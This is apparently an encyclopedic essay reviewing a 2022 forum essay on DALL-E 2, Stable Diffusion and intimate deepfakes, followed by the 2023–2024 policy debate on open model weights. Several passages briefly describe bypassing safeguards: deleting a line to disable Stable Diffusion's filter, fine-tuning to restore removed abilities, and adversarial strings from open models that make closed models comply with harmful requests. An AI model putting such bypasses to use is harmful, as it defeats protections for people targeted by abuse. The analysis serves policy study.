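# "The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy": the 2022 warning about open image models

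## April to October 2022: DALL-E 2 and the open release of Stable Diffusion

"The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy" is an essay about how a risky AI capability can spread after one company has demonstrated it. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted it in November 2022 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two online forums whose users often discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Their case study is text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. In April 2022 the American company OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which people could use only under the company's supervision. In August the start-up Stability AI and its partners released a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download. Some users almost immediately used it to make intimate deepfakes, which are synthetic sexual images or videos of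 real people who have not consented to them. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew hold both companies responsible.

### How the models work, and who controls them

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are both diffusion models. To train one, developers take a large collection of pictures, mix random noise into each, and have a neural network guess the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the research on which Stable Diffusion rests, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible like this:

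$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here x is the original picture, ε is the added noise, and x_t is the noisy picture at step t, where a higher t means more noise. The network's estimate of the noise is ε_θ, and the formula averages the squared error of that estimate over many pictures and noise levels. Once the network is trained, the program can make a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little of the estimated noise at each of 25 to 1,000 steps. To generate a picture from text, another network turns the prompt into numbers that guide each step.

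Running diffusion pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues wrote that training the strongest earlier diffusion models took hundreds of days of graphics-processor time. They instead compressed each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, ran the diffusion there, and expanded the result back into a picture. This "latent" diffusion later allowed Stable Diffusion to run on a home computer.

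In the formula, θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. DALL-E 2 is a closed model because OpenAI kept the weights and offered only a service. Each prompt goes to OpenAI's computers, so the company can refuse it, check the picture before sending it back, and log the account that submitted it. When a new kind of abuse appears, the company can change its filters for every user at once.

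Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, although the 2022 essay uses the term "open-source". Its weights fit in a file of a few gigabytes, which people download and run on their own machines, where the developer cannot see their prompts or images. The developer can later release a version with stronger safeguards but cannot recall the old one, because existing copies still work and their owners can make more.

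### DALL-E 2's safeguards and risk report

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 slowly. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that in February 2022 the company invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, an exercise known as red-teaming. One of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only. OpenAI agreed, and at first gave access to about 400 people, made up of staff, board members, and academics and artists it had picked. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that by 18 May users had made over 3 million images and the company was ready to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. The waiting list ended in late September.

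Casper and colleagues count ten safeguards, which fall into five kinds.

| Kind | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Data | Curated the training pictures to avoid offensive content |
| Testing | Tested the model itself; had an independent red team look for problems |
| Access | Withheld the architecture and weights; made users sign up and explain their purpose; made them wait |
| Filters | Blocked prompts with explicit content or famous names; screened the finished images; kept updating its systems |
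| Bans | Suspended or banned users who entered too many suspicious prompts |

Only data curation directly affects the model's weights, since the sign-up form, filters and bans are part of the service around the model. Curation also had a drawback. Vox reported that when OpenAI removed sexual content from the training set, the model produced fewer images of women in general.

OpenAI also restricted uploads. Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at the company, said in *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, an interview with the Californian public broadcaster KQED, that users could upload pictures for editing but not pictures of people. The measures seemed to work. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case in which a user had got particularly offensive content out of DALL-E 2, but their evidence was anecdotal. It came from Reddit posts by people who had tried and failed, and had often lost their accounts.

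OpenAI also published a risk report, *DALL·E 2 Preview Risks and Limitations*, by Pamela Mishkin and four colleagues. "The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy" criticizes the report for offering only a cursory remark about DALL-E 2 accelerating good and bad uses of generated images. It also says the report "failed to make any mention of copycatting", which is too strong. Vox quoted a sentence from the report warning that the demonstration "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics", which is very close to the essay's own account of how a proof of concept spreads. But a warning about investment is much less than an analysis of what happens when a rival publishes a similar model without the controls, so the milder criticism is still fair.

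The way OpenAI framed its risk work may explain the gap. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) argue in the DALL-E 2 paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, that people should judge such a model's risks in its particular deployment context, including its guardrails and who has access. They refer readers to Mishkin's report for an analysis of OpenAI's own preview service. An assessment of that kind doesn't cover another company's model, which may have different guardrails or none. Yet OpenAI knew rivals were close. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox that some of its researchers were eager to release DALL-E 2 because "others were catching up".

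### The release of Stable Diffusion

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge-fund analyst who put his own fortune into open AI research, backed Stability AI, which was founded in 2020. The company paid for the computing power behind Stable Diffusion, but much of the research was done elsewhere. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the project, and the non-profit LAION supplied the training data.

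Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in stages. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, published in the first half of August, the company offered the weights to researchers on request through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and promised a public release "soon". More than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and took a few seconds per image.

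Stable Diffusion's weights then leaked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, based on a single TechCrunch article, dates the leak to 17 August and places it on 4chan, an anonymous message board whose users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model. People had the model for five days before any public licence covered it.

Around the same time, Stability AI opened DreamStudio, a website where people could use the model without downloading it. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) noted that the site restricted sexual and violent prompts, but that the downloadable model, which people could run on their own computers, would not.

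The public release followed on 22 August. A week later, in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote, "They released the whole thing." Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two protections. The first was the licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which allows commercial and non-commercial use, makes users responsible for legal and ethical conduct, and must accompany every copy that people pass on. Such a licence gives grounds for action against an identified user but doesn't prevent anyone from generating a picture. The second was a safety filter, a separate program that checked finished images and was switched on by default. Users could remove the filter, and the company described its settings as easy to adjust.

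Casper and colleagues write that Stability AI meant to give the model only to approved applicants on 22 August, but the leak defeated that plan. Stability AI's two posts place the restricted stage earlier in the month and describe 22 August as the public release. If the posts are right, the leak brought uncontrolled use forward by less than a week, and the company's own decision to release the model publicly mattered more.

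Mostaque defended that decision in advance. In remarks reported by The Decoder, he said that some people are "simply unpleasant and weird", but he thought the technology would become widespread anyway and called it paternalistic not to trust society with it. He also expected the large community of developers working on an open model to produce countermeasures. Hany Farid, a deepfake expert at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite view in the interview with KQED. His laboratory had got Stable Diffusion running in about an hour, and in his opinion OpenAI's thoughtful safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore", because overall safety depends on the least restricted system. His phrase "zero guardrails" overlooks the filter and the licence, though they made little difference to a user determined to get round them.

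### Inpainting and DreamBooth

A model that works only from text prompts is poorly suited to depicting a private individual. It may have learned a film star's face from thousands of captioned photographs, but its training data included none of the user's neighbour. Two techniques removed this limit.

Inpainting lets a user mark part of a picture for the model to fill with new content that fits the rest. Rombach and colleagues presented it as a way to repair damaged images or remove unwanted objects, and DALL-E 2 offered it too. OpenAI could refuse photographs of people because uploads passed through its service, but someone running Stable Diffusion at home could start with any photograph, including one showing a real person's face.

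Google researchers published *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li et al., 2022) in August 2022, the month Stable Diffusion was released. They observed that text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2, could not keep a particular subject recognisable from one picture to the next. They addressed this with fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small set of examples. The method needs three to five photographs of a subject, whereas an earlier method for personalising a face generator needed around 100. The model learns to connect the subject with a new word, which then works in prompts like any other. When the subject is a particular dog, the researchers also train the model on pictures of dogs it generated before fine-tuning, so that it doesn't forget what dogs in general look like.

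The researchers tested DreamBooth on 30 subjects, all of them objects or animals. In a later revision of the paper, which reports results with Stable Diffusion, evaluators judged DreamBooth more faithful to the subject in 68% of comparisons and a rival method in 22%. The technique can also be applied to people, and Casper and colleagues cited its use on specific people as a main reason why the new models were more dangerous than Photoshop. This fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a user needs either the weights or a service that will do the work. Casper and colleagues wrote that by November, free tools let people without any programming skill use both techniques with an unfiltered Stable Diffusion.

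### Was Stable Diffusion a "copycat"?

Casper and colleagues call Stable Diffusion a copycat of DALL-E 2 and write that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 as "a principal source of inspiration". The dates of the research make this doubtful, because Rombach and colleagues released their latent diffusion paper and trained models in December 2021, four months before the DALL-E 2 paper. They also warned that cheaper image generation would make manipulated pictures easier to produce, and that deepfakes disproportionately affect women.

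DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion also differ in design. DALL-E 2 first turns a caption into a numerical summary of a possible picture, using an earlier OpenAI model named CLIP. A diffusion model then generates a small image from that summary, and two more models enlarge it. Stable Diffusion runs its diffusion in the compressed space that Rombach's group had described. Ramesh and colleagues also drew on that group's work for DALL-E 2, citing the latent diffusion paper and following it in training their enlarging models.

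The Munich group was also close behind in quality. Image quality was usually measured by FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones and gives lower scores to closer matches. On the same standard collection of captioned photographs, DALL-E 2 scored 10.39 and GLIDE, OpenAI's previous model from December 2021, scored 12.24. The Munich group's best latent diffusion model scored 12.63 with about a quarter of GLIDE's parameters. That score comes from the April 2022 revision of the group's paper, so it doesn't establish how good the group's text-to-image model was in December. But the model nearly matched GLIDE by April, the month the DALL-E 2 paper appeared, which left the group little time to imitate DALL-E 2.

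Stability AI acknowledged DALL-E 2 as one of several influences. In its launch announcement, the company wrote that the model built on latent diffusion "combined with insights from" the work of its own developer Katherine Crowson, DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen "and many others". The word "principal" comes from the essay. OpenAI's clearest practical contribution was the older CLIP, because the team used a CLIP-based model to select the more attractive pictures for training.

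Whether DALL-E 2 motivated or helped fund Stable Diffusion is harder to judge. Stability AI trained the model in roughly the month before the August announcement, after DALL-E 2 had shown the public what such systems could do. This timing fits the essay's claim that a successful demonstration makes imitators easier to fund, and OpenAI had predicted the same effect in its own risk report. But the first DALL-E in early 2021, GLIDE and Imagen were also demonstrations, and Stability AI was already supporting LAION's data collection. The excitement over DALL-E 2 may have brought Stable Diffusion forward by some months, but nothing in the public record establishes this, and the research behind the open model was under way regardless.

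## November 2022: the essay's argument and the first objections

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote two versions of their essay. The LessWrong version is shorter, and its main lesson is that AI companies should not race to build powerful systems first. The EA Forum version, written for a slightly wider audience, adds long passages on regulation, the courts and public opinion. The story of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion is worded nearly the same in both, and readers on both forums challenged it.

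### The harm, and how much the new models added

Casper and colleagues list five risks of text-to-image models: copyright disputes, the collection of sensitive data, demographic bias, disinformation through pictures of events that never happened, and intimate deepfakes. They concentrate on intimate deepfakes because they consider them the most striking abuse and possibly the one regulators are least equipped to handle. They cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, almost all of them showing women. They also describe a journalist who received death threats and stopped writing for months after a fake sex video of her went viral. They argue that disinformation had drawn attention away from such victims, and that powerful people have the most to fear from fake news. Police, they note, had told victims of sexual deepfakes simply to "go offline".

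Deepfakes were therefore doing serious harm before Stable Diffusion, and the case against the new models depends on how much easier they made deepfakes to produce. Casper and colleagues thought the difference was enormous: "If Photoshop is like a musket, Stable Diffusion is like an assault rifle." They write that earlier methods required many pictures of the victim, a lot of time, or skill.

Two commenters doubted this. One, on the EA Forum, had spent a week with Stable Diffusion and found that photorealistic fakes took so long to make that Photoshop was probably easier. This commenter expected people to use the model more for political mockery than for deception. Another, on LessWrong, pointed out that an article linked in the essay called the results "much too rough" to pass for real nude photographs. The same commenter added that a forger with Photoshop can paste a face onto another body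 and doesn't need countless pictures to do it.

One of the authors replied on LessWrong that the article dated from 24 August, two days after the public release, and that the tools had improved since. The author had seen realistic examples and had got several people banned from social media by reporting them. Another reader linked to a deepfake forum where a user vouched for Stable Diffusion, but the sceptic answered that this user was not a beginner. The authors had good grounds for saying that realistic fakes were possible, but much weaker grounds for saying that an unskilled person could make them with almost no effort.

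Outside opinion soon moved towards the essay's view. In December, the article *Advances in deepfake technology* (2022) warned people that a few pictures on social media now left them open to realistic fakes. Farid (2022), in *Text-to-image AI is a powerful, easy technology for making art — and fakes*, wrote that month that the new generators "could add jet fuel" to existing abuses. A method that works from a few photographs removes the need for much data, but a fair comparison with Photoshop would also need figures on time and skill, and nobody in the forum discussions offered any.

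No one knew how many people the new models had harmed, either. A commenter on the EA Forum asked whether the number was something like 100 a year, which would be sad but small beside the possible extinction of humanity by AI. One of the authors asked where the 100 came from and pointed to a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online. That study counted deepfakes rather than victims and predates Stable Diffusion by three years, so it can't show how many people the new models had harmed. The author had a better answer to the comparison with extinction. Casper and colleagues recommend less racing, copying and open release to reduce both dangers, so readers don't have to choose between them.

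### From image models to more dangerous AI

The general argument has four steps:

1. Safeguards on one model don't protect the public if another developer can reproduce the model without them.
2. A successful demonstration makes reproduction easier to fund, even if the developer keeps the details secret.
3. Few organisations can produce a new capability first, so these "originators" are the best point of control.
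4. More dangerous AI could spread in the same way.

Casper and colleagues write that the "weakest access link" determines how accessible a technology is. This is true of the supply of abusive images, because anyone OpenAI refused could turn to Stable Diffusion. They go too far when they add that publishing a model's training details "totally annuls" all other limits on access. In the same passage, they defend imperfect restrictions because friction hinders some abusers. OpenAI's restrictions did add friction, at least from April to August, when the public had no open model of similar quality.

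The claim about demonstrations is plausible, since investors will more readily pay for something they have seen working. Casper and colleagues name two other copycats of DALL-E 2, Midjourney and eDiffi, and say that BLOOM, an open language model, had copied OpenAI's GPT-3. But BLOOM took about two years to appear, and the core research behind Stable Diffusion was older than DALL-E 2, so the examples are weak evidence of how fast a demonstration produces copies. If merely knowing that something is possible sets off copying, a developer can't prevent it by guarding the weights or withholding the method. The only complete remedy is not to build the model, or at least not to show it to anyone, so the essay's argument against careless release leads it to call for less research.

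One commenter objected, "If OpenAI decides not to work on it, someone else will." An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog describes a harsher version of this worry, that developers who hold back only leave the field to less scrupulous ones. According to the article, such beliefs help explain why proposals to contain advanced AI had attracted little attention.

Casper and colleagues concede that AI generators of offensive content were "probably always inevitable", but give three reasons why OpenAI's choice still mattered. Without it, the generators would have come later, leaving more time for regulation and safety work. They also need not have come through companies that profited while claiming to be blameless. Finally, society may still be able to avoid similar problems with more powerful systems. For image models, only the first reason answers the objection that the generators were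 inevitable, because the second concerns blame and the third concerns future systems. The delay would probably have been a few months at most, which is little time for a legislature to act.

Casper and colleagues argued that originators make a good target because inventing is harder than copying and takes great resources and talent, and because the inventor has much influence over how a technology spreads. Christoffersen, commenting as philljkc, argued that origination is therefore also the easiest stage at which to solve the coordination problem. The history of Stable Diffusion fits this argument poorly. Its central method came from the Munich group, so a regulator who watched only OpenAI would have missed it. Controlling originators works better when the first version and every copy need resources that few organisations have.

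One commenter wanted to regulate use instead. The commenter wrote that society lets scientists develop gene editing but regulates its applications, and could treat image generation the same way by making it a crime to create or share deepfake pornography. Another reader, on LessWrong, also preferred legislation and law enforcement to "strangling the technology in the crib". Christoffersen replied that rules on use would satisfy him if they worked, but that nobody yet had good technical means to prevent misuse or enforce compliance. He thought developers might want to delay the most powerful successors until such means existed. His reply is most convincing for anonymous abuse on home computers, which the police can rarely observe, and less so for sharing, which usually leaves traces on a platform.

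For the final step, the essay mentions video generators, later GPT models and "advanced generalist agents". Christoffersen called this pattern the essay's core takeaway and said it was valid even for readers who think DALL-E 2 itself is harmless. A commenter agreed, adding that the risk of extinction depends on the least safe developer. But a single case can show only that the pattern is possible. Stable Diffusion ran on a home computer, and a system that needs a data centre would be harder to copy and to misuse in private.

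A later forum post, *Where are all the deepfakes*, raises a different doubt. Its author had expected that once enough people had a dangerous technology, someone would use it with bad consequences, and was puzzled that so few deepfakes went viral. The author wrote that the same reasoning about larger risks might also be flawed. A reply suggested that the technology might not be convincing enough yet. Virality is a reasonable test for political disinformation but a poor one for intimate deepfakes, which can ruin a person's life after reaching only an employer or a classroom. Still, the post shows that access alone doesn't predict the amount or kind of harm that follows.

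### Three principles for releasing a model

Casper and colleagues want companies to be accountable for all the foreseeable consequences of their systems, including uses the companies forbid. They propose three conditions for responsible development.

**Fixed scope of function.** Developers should build a model for a defined purpose and make it hard to use for anything else. For example, they could train it on narrower data or penalise outputs outside its purpose during training. When a commenter suggested that image models could replace wordy slides with clear diagrams, Christoffersen welcomed the idea but said that a smaller collection of graphics would probably be enough to train such a model, without "all images on the internet".

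A model trained only on diagrams would be a poor tool for sexual abuse. It might also draw worse diagrams, because broad training data lets a model handle unfamiliar requests. As another commenter put it, broad technologies are more likely to be dangerous but also more likely to be valuable. The condition is especially hard to meet for an open-weight model, because users can fine-tune it with techniques such as DreamBooth, and the authors name no method that would prevent this.

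"The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy" recommends that developers limit access by deciding before release who can use a system and what they can take from it. Its suggestions include filtering prompts and outputs, allowing only a restricted list of users, and keeping information about the model secret. It also suggests banning screenshots and the copying of outputs, which makes little sense for an image generator because users want to keep the pictures.

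The authors argued that, since no restriction is perfect, developers should set out every possible cost and benefit and argue honestly that the benefits are greater. They judged that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion failed this test "as they have been rolled out", because they offered no fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment.

This judgement drew more opposition than any other part of the essay. One commenter wrote that someone in the 1910s could have condemned film in the same words, as mere entertainment that also served propaganda. One author replied that film had obvious uses in education and communication, and asked what comparable uses image models would have. Readers soon suggested some, including explanatory diagrams and the work of game developers, interior designers and amateur artists who can't afford paid software.

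Another commenter compared the models to cameras, which voyeurs use for sex crimes but which society doesn't regulate for that reason. The comparison is good, though a voyeur must get a camera near the victim, while someone with DreamBooth needs only pictures the victim has posted online. The author had also warned that ranking entertainment above preventing sex crime would be politically untenable and would damage effective altruism, the charitable movement around the EA Forum. The commenter replied, correctly, that this was a point about public relations and that the question should be decided by weighing costs and benefits.

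Christoffersen then defended a narrower position. He said that not every version of these models was harmful, but he objected to a culture of releasing them "blindly", without arguing for their benefits or describing their harms. This position is easier to defend than the verdict on image models as a whole, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it is unfair to OpenAI, which had at least published a risk report.

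### Proposals for researchers, regulators and the public

Casper and colleagues ask researchers to curtail work on advanced capabilities, such as DALL-E 2, the forthcoming GPT-4 and video generators. They prefer narrow models, work on preventing harm, and systems that help victims seek redress. They allow an exception when progress is inevitable within a certain time and the only choice is between a more and a less dangerous model. OpenAI might have claimed this exception, since it knew that rivals were close. But the public ended up with both the guarded DALL-E 2 and the unguarded Stable Diffusion, rather than one in place of the other.

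Casper and colleagues denied on both forums that they wanted to ban anything. They were mostly asking for voluntary restraint, such as researchers declining to build GPT-4, and for public criticism of companies that refused. Yet in the LessWrong version they also write that developers ought not to build "unwieldy general models" at all if restrictions on them can't work in practice. In the EA Forum version they call for baseline safety requirements before release, with enforcement against violators. If a general-purpose model could never meet such requirements, enforcing them would amount to banning it. The denial is accurate about an outright government ban on image generators, but the essay did have the restrictive side that critics described.

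The authors thought licences and terms of use offered little control. Stability AI never had to accept OpenAI's terms, and neither did anyone who used Stable Diffusion. They also cited research by Peng and colleagues, who found that developers had reused many non-commercial datasets in derivatives with commercial licences.

For originators, "The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy" pointed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which can seek a court order to stop a harmful practice. After Google's social network Buzz exposed users' frequent contacts in 2010, the FTC obtained a settlement that required Google to run a privacy programme and undergo regular independent audits. After a later settlement over children's privacy, YouTube began requiring creators to mark videos made for children and stopped tracking viewers of those videos for advertising.

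Casper and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these precedents. The FTC usually acts after the harm, and finding the faults of a new technology is expensive. Companies may even avoid looking for problems to limit their liability. The Buzz case also rested on deception, because Google had broken promises in its privacy policy. OpenAI and Stability AI made no similar promises about their models and left users responsible for what they generated. US law also lets the FTC pursue unfair practices that involve no broken promise, but the essay doesn't develop this option. It concludes that the law should set expectations in advance, which would require more than the powers it describes.

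"The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy" tentatively proposes research into detecting copied models, similar to YouTube's tool for finding copied videos, as a response to copycatters. But it suggests that originators may not enforce their rights, because copies may add to the excitement around their technology. A detector for copied models would also have found little copying in Stable Diffusion, which had its own design and weights.

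For platforms that distribute abusive images, the essay adopts remedies from *The Fight for Privacy* by Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Victims should be able to sue under a pseudonym to avoid further exposure, and courts should be able to order platforms to remove, block or de-link intimate images. These measures have a practical advantage over most of the essay's other proposals because a victim can seek an order against a platform without knowing who made the picture or with which model. Private lawsuits can also continue when an agency lacks money or political support. But these remedies come after the damage, so Casper and colleagues also want earlier controls.

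"The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy" describes public disapproval as perhaps the "last best line of defense". It calls for public criticism of OpenAI, Stability AI and Hugging Face, as well as of the users who make abusive images. It labels Hugging Face a "repeat offender" because the company had earlier hosted GPT-4chan, a language model that produced hate speech. The essay also expresses regret that the television show *Last Week Tonight* had presented only the fun side of AI images. Such criticism can influence a company that cares about its reputation, but not an anonymous user who already has the model weights.

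### The case against racing

OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both hoped to be first to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, so that they could manage it responsibly. Casper and colleagues liken this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can compete with the leader. They give four reasons against the strategy:

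- Racing brings transformative AI sooner and so makes it more dangerous, especially when several companies compete.
- Nobody should trust a few people, such as the companies' leaders Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, to control it alone.
- OpenAI's handling of DALL-E 2, including its risk report and its haste to profit, gives people less reason to trust the company.
- Rivals may copy the leader's system, so that even a responsible leader could not keep control.

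The objections to speed and to concentrated power would hold even if DALL-E 2 had never existed. The complaint about OpenAI's conduct is weaker than the authors suggest, because it rests partly on their overstated criticism of the risk report. One commenter was harsher than the authors, comparing the companies' safety claims to a tobacco firm's claim that its research makes tobacco safe.

The case study adds the problem of copying, which is an objection to the racing strategy on its own terms, since being first is of little use if the lead lasts only a few months. But "The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy" predicts that copying transformative AI would merely "broaden the set of technocrats" in control, whereas Stable Diffusion, the copy in its own example, went to anyone with a suitable computer. The example is therefore good evidence that a lead can disappear quickly, but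 it gives little support to the prediction that power would stay with a small group afterwards.

A complaint about the word "anarchy" in the title also concerned who should hold power. A LessWrong commenter objected to using a word for the absence of central authority to describe a failure of safety, and wanted a "pro-social anarchy" in which everyone has capable AI and people use their own filters to avoid images that violate others' dignity. A co-author replied that "anarchy" meant a lack of barriers to misuse, and that the essay opposed monopolies too. The commenter apologised for skimming the essay. Voluntary filters would do little for a victim whose harassers choose not to use them. Still, Casper and colleagues ask for both tight limits on access and "meaningful democratization", and they don't explain who would decide how a powerful model is used if neither its developer nor the general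 public can be trusted with it.

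## 2023 to 2026: the debate over releasing model weights

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew's essay found a small audience, earning 55 points on the EA Forum and 12 on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for technical research. Three longer papers soon covered much of the same ground without citing it. The first, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), lists 217 references, including OpenAI's risk report on DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's release post. The second was *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The third, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), cites Casper only for a later paper about auditing AI. Nothing in these papers suggests that the researchers got their questions from the essay.

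### The case for withholding some models

Seger works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. She and her colleagues were mainly worried about future models that match or beat people at a broad range of mental tasks and might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They argued that developers should not release the weights of some such models, at least at first. Several of their reasons apply just as well to Stable Diffusion.

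Developers can't take back model weights once they release them, and users can remove the safeguards. Users could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting a single line of code. They can also fine-tune a model to restore abilities that its developer removed. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can at least inspect the examples a customer uploads. The developer of an open model also can't count on people to install a safer version. Software updates usually benefit the user, but a safety update removes an ability, so someone who wants nude pictures has a reason to keep the old model.

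Open weights can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This goes further than the essay's "weakest access link", because people can use the open model to get past another model's refusal.

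Supporters of openness reply that publication also helps defenders. This is often true of ordinary software, because attackers would probably find a flaw anyway, and programmers can fix it quickly and send out the fix automatically. Seger and colleagues doubt that this carries over to advanced AI, where developers may not understand the cause of a fault and often have only partial remedies. They call this conclusion tentative. The comparison with software is even weaker for intimate deepfakes, because the victim usually doesn't use the model and has nothing to update.

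Seger and colleagues make narrower proposals than the essay does. They think open release has so far done much more good than harm, and they don't ask anyone to withdraw image generators. They recommend that before releasing a highly capable model, developers assess what people could do with it after fine-tuning, and consider releasing it in stages or giving access only to vetted researchers and auditors. Governments could enforce this through liability or licences. They also point out that narrow models can be dangerous, since researchers have shown that drug-discovery tools can help design chemical weapons. The essay's advice to build models with a fixed, limited purpose may therefore reduce misuse, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

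### Marginal risk and intimate deepfakes

Kapoor and colleagues, a group led from Princeton and Stanford, identify five properties that distinguish open-weight models: wider access, freer customisation, use on the user's own machine, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and its inability to monitor use. The first three bring most of the benefits. A hospital can use a model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can repeat earlier experiments, which they can't do once a closed developer retires its model. Smaller firms can build products on a model they could not afford to train, and people outside the large companies can help decide what a model may produce.

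The group cautions that much research also needs the training data, which developers often keep private, and that open weights do little to change how few companies supply AI chips. Its list of benefits is still far broader than the "entertainment" that the 2022 essay credited to image models, though many of the group's examples concern language models.

Their main contribution is a method for judging marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. It has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues work through for intimate deepfakes:

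| Step | Finding for intimate deepfakes |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures |
| 2. Establish the existing risk | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already served this purpose; by 2020 people had used one bot on the messaging app Telegram to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| 3. Establish the existing defences | The older programs had spread too widely to control, but platforms could remove images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinated removals |
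| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Users can fine-tune open models to depict a specific person, non-experts can then use the result, and guardrails are easy to get round; several real cases caused clear harm |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Nobody can stop the spread of models that run on a laptop or phone, but platforms can act against models tailored for abuse and against the images |
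| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | People will go on misusing models already released, and abusers can move to anonymous or encrypted services |

The group concluded that open models pose "considerable marginal risk at present" and that good defences seem hard to find. But in the same paper, it rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, at least for the models of early 2024. It also assessed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six.

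The fourth step helps with the dispute over Photoshop among the essay's readers. Making a realistic fake of a particular person could still take skill, as the sceptics said. But once one skilled user fine-tunes and shares a model, many unskilled users can make pictures with it. So the essay was right that the new models lowered the barrier, even if not every beginner could do the whole job alone. However, Kapoor and colleagues rely on reported incidents and give no figures for the time saved or the number of additional victims.

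Their fifth step leads to a different policy from the essay's. Casper and colleagues wanted to control the originator of a dangerous capability before it spread. By 2024 it was too late to do that for image generators, so the remaining points of control were the platforms that host specialised models and the sites that carry the pictures.

The method's results also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. A company releasing another image generator in 2024 could argue that its model added little risk because Stable Diffusion was already available. The next company could say the same, and a series of releases that each look harmless could together make abuse much easier. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with other baselines, such as a restricted release of the same model, which would partly correct this problem. They also say their method can't determine whether to release a model,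 because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits.

### The case for openness, and the US government's position

Eiras and colleagues conclude that the benefits of open release "significantly outweigh" the added risks. They want laws against improper use, but no restrictions on developing open models and no liability for developers whose models don't encourage misuse. They also think safety testing and documentation should remain voluntary. Meta, a prominent publisher of open-weight models, paid for travel and organised the workshop where the project began, though it had no editorial say.

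The group concedes that developers can't recall an open model, but argues that closed models are less secure than they look. Users can bypass their safeguards, and the weights can leak, as happened when an early customer of the French company Mistral passed on one of its models. The group also expects attackers to lose interest in old open models as better closed ones appear. This is plausible for a fraudster who needs the most capable system, but someone making intimate deepfakes has reason to keep using an older model if it produces images that the better ones block.

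The case is weakest on deepfakes. Eiras and colleagues put all deepfakes in one category and rate the safeguards against large-scale attacks as "Excellent", but they rate the skill and resources needed to target one individual as "Low". Most intimate deepfakes target individuals, so the "Excellent" rating doesn't apply to them. The "Low" rating is consistent with the warning from Kapoor's group. Eiras's group accepts that some harm to individuals may be impossible to prevent and asks society to support the victims afterwards.

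Eiras and colleagues are more persuasive about the concentration of power. They argue that if one company or government alone controlled an AI far more capable than today's, nobody else could keep it in check, whereas open weights would let regulators and citizens use the same technology. Casper and colleagues shared this worry but proposed tight limits on access. Wide access would distribute power more evenly, but it would also give the technology to people who want to do harm, and Eiras and colleagues assume rather than show that the defenders would keep up.

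The US government had to choose a policy while this was unresolved. An executive order of October 2023 required the Department of Commerce to report on open-weight models. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. "Dual-use" means having both civilian and military applications. NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights, but also too little to conclude "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It recommended that the government monitor the risks. In its fact sheet, NTIA presents the policy as support for small companies, researchers and non-profits that build on open models.

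NTIA argued that a ban would prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to judge these models. That is a good reason not to restrict models whose likely harms are small or repairable. The argument is weaker when the harm would be severe, because the government can lift a restriction later but can't undo a release.

### Disinformation and trust in recordings

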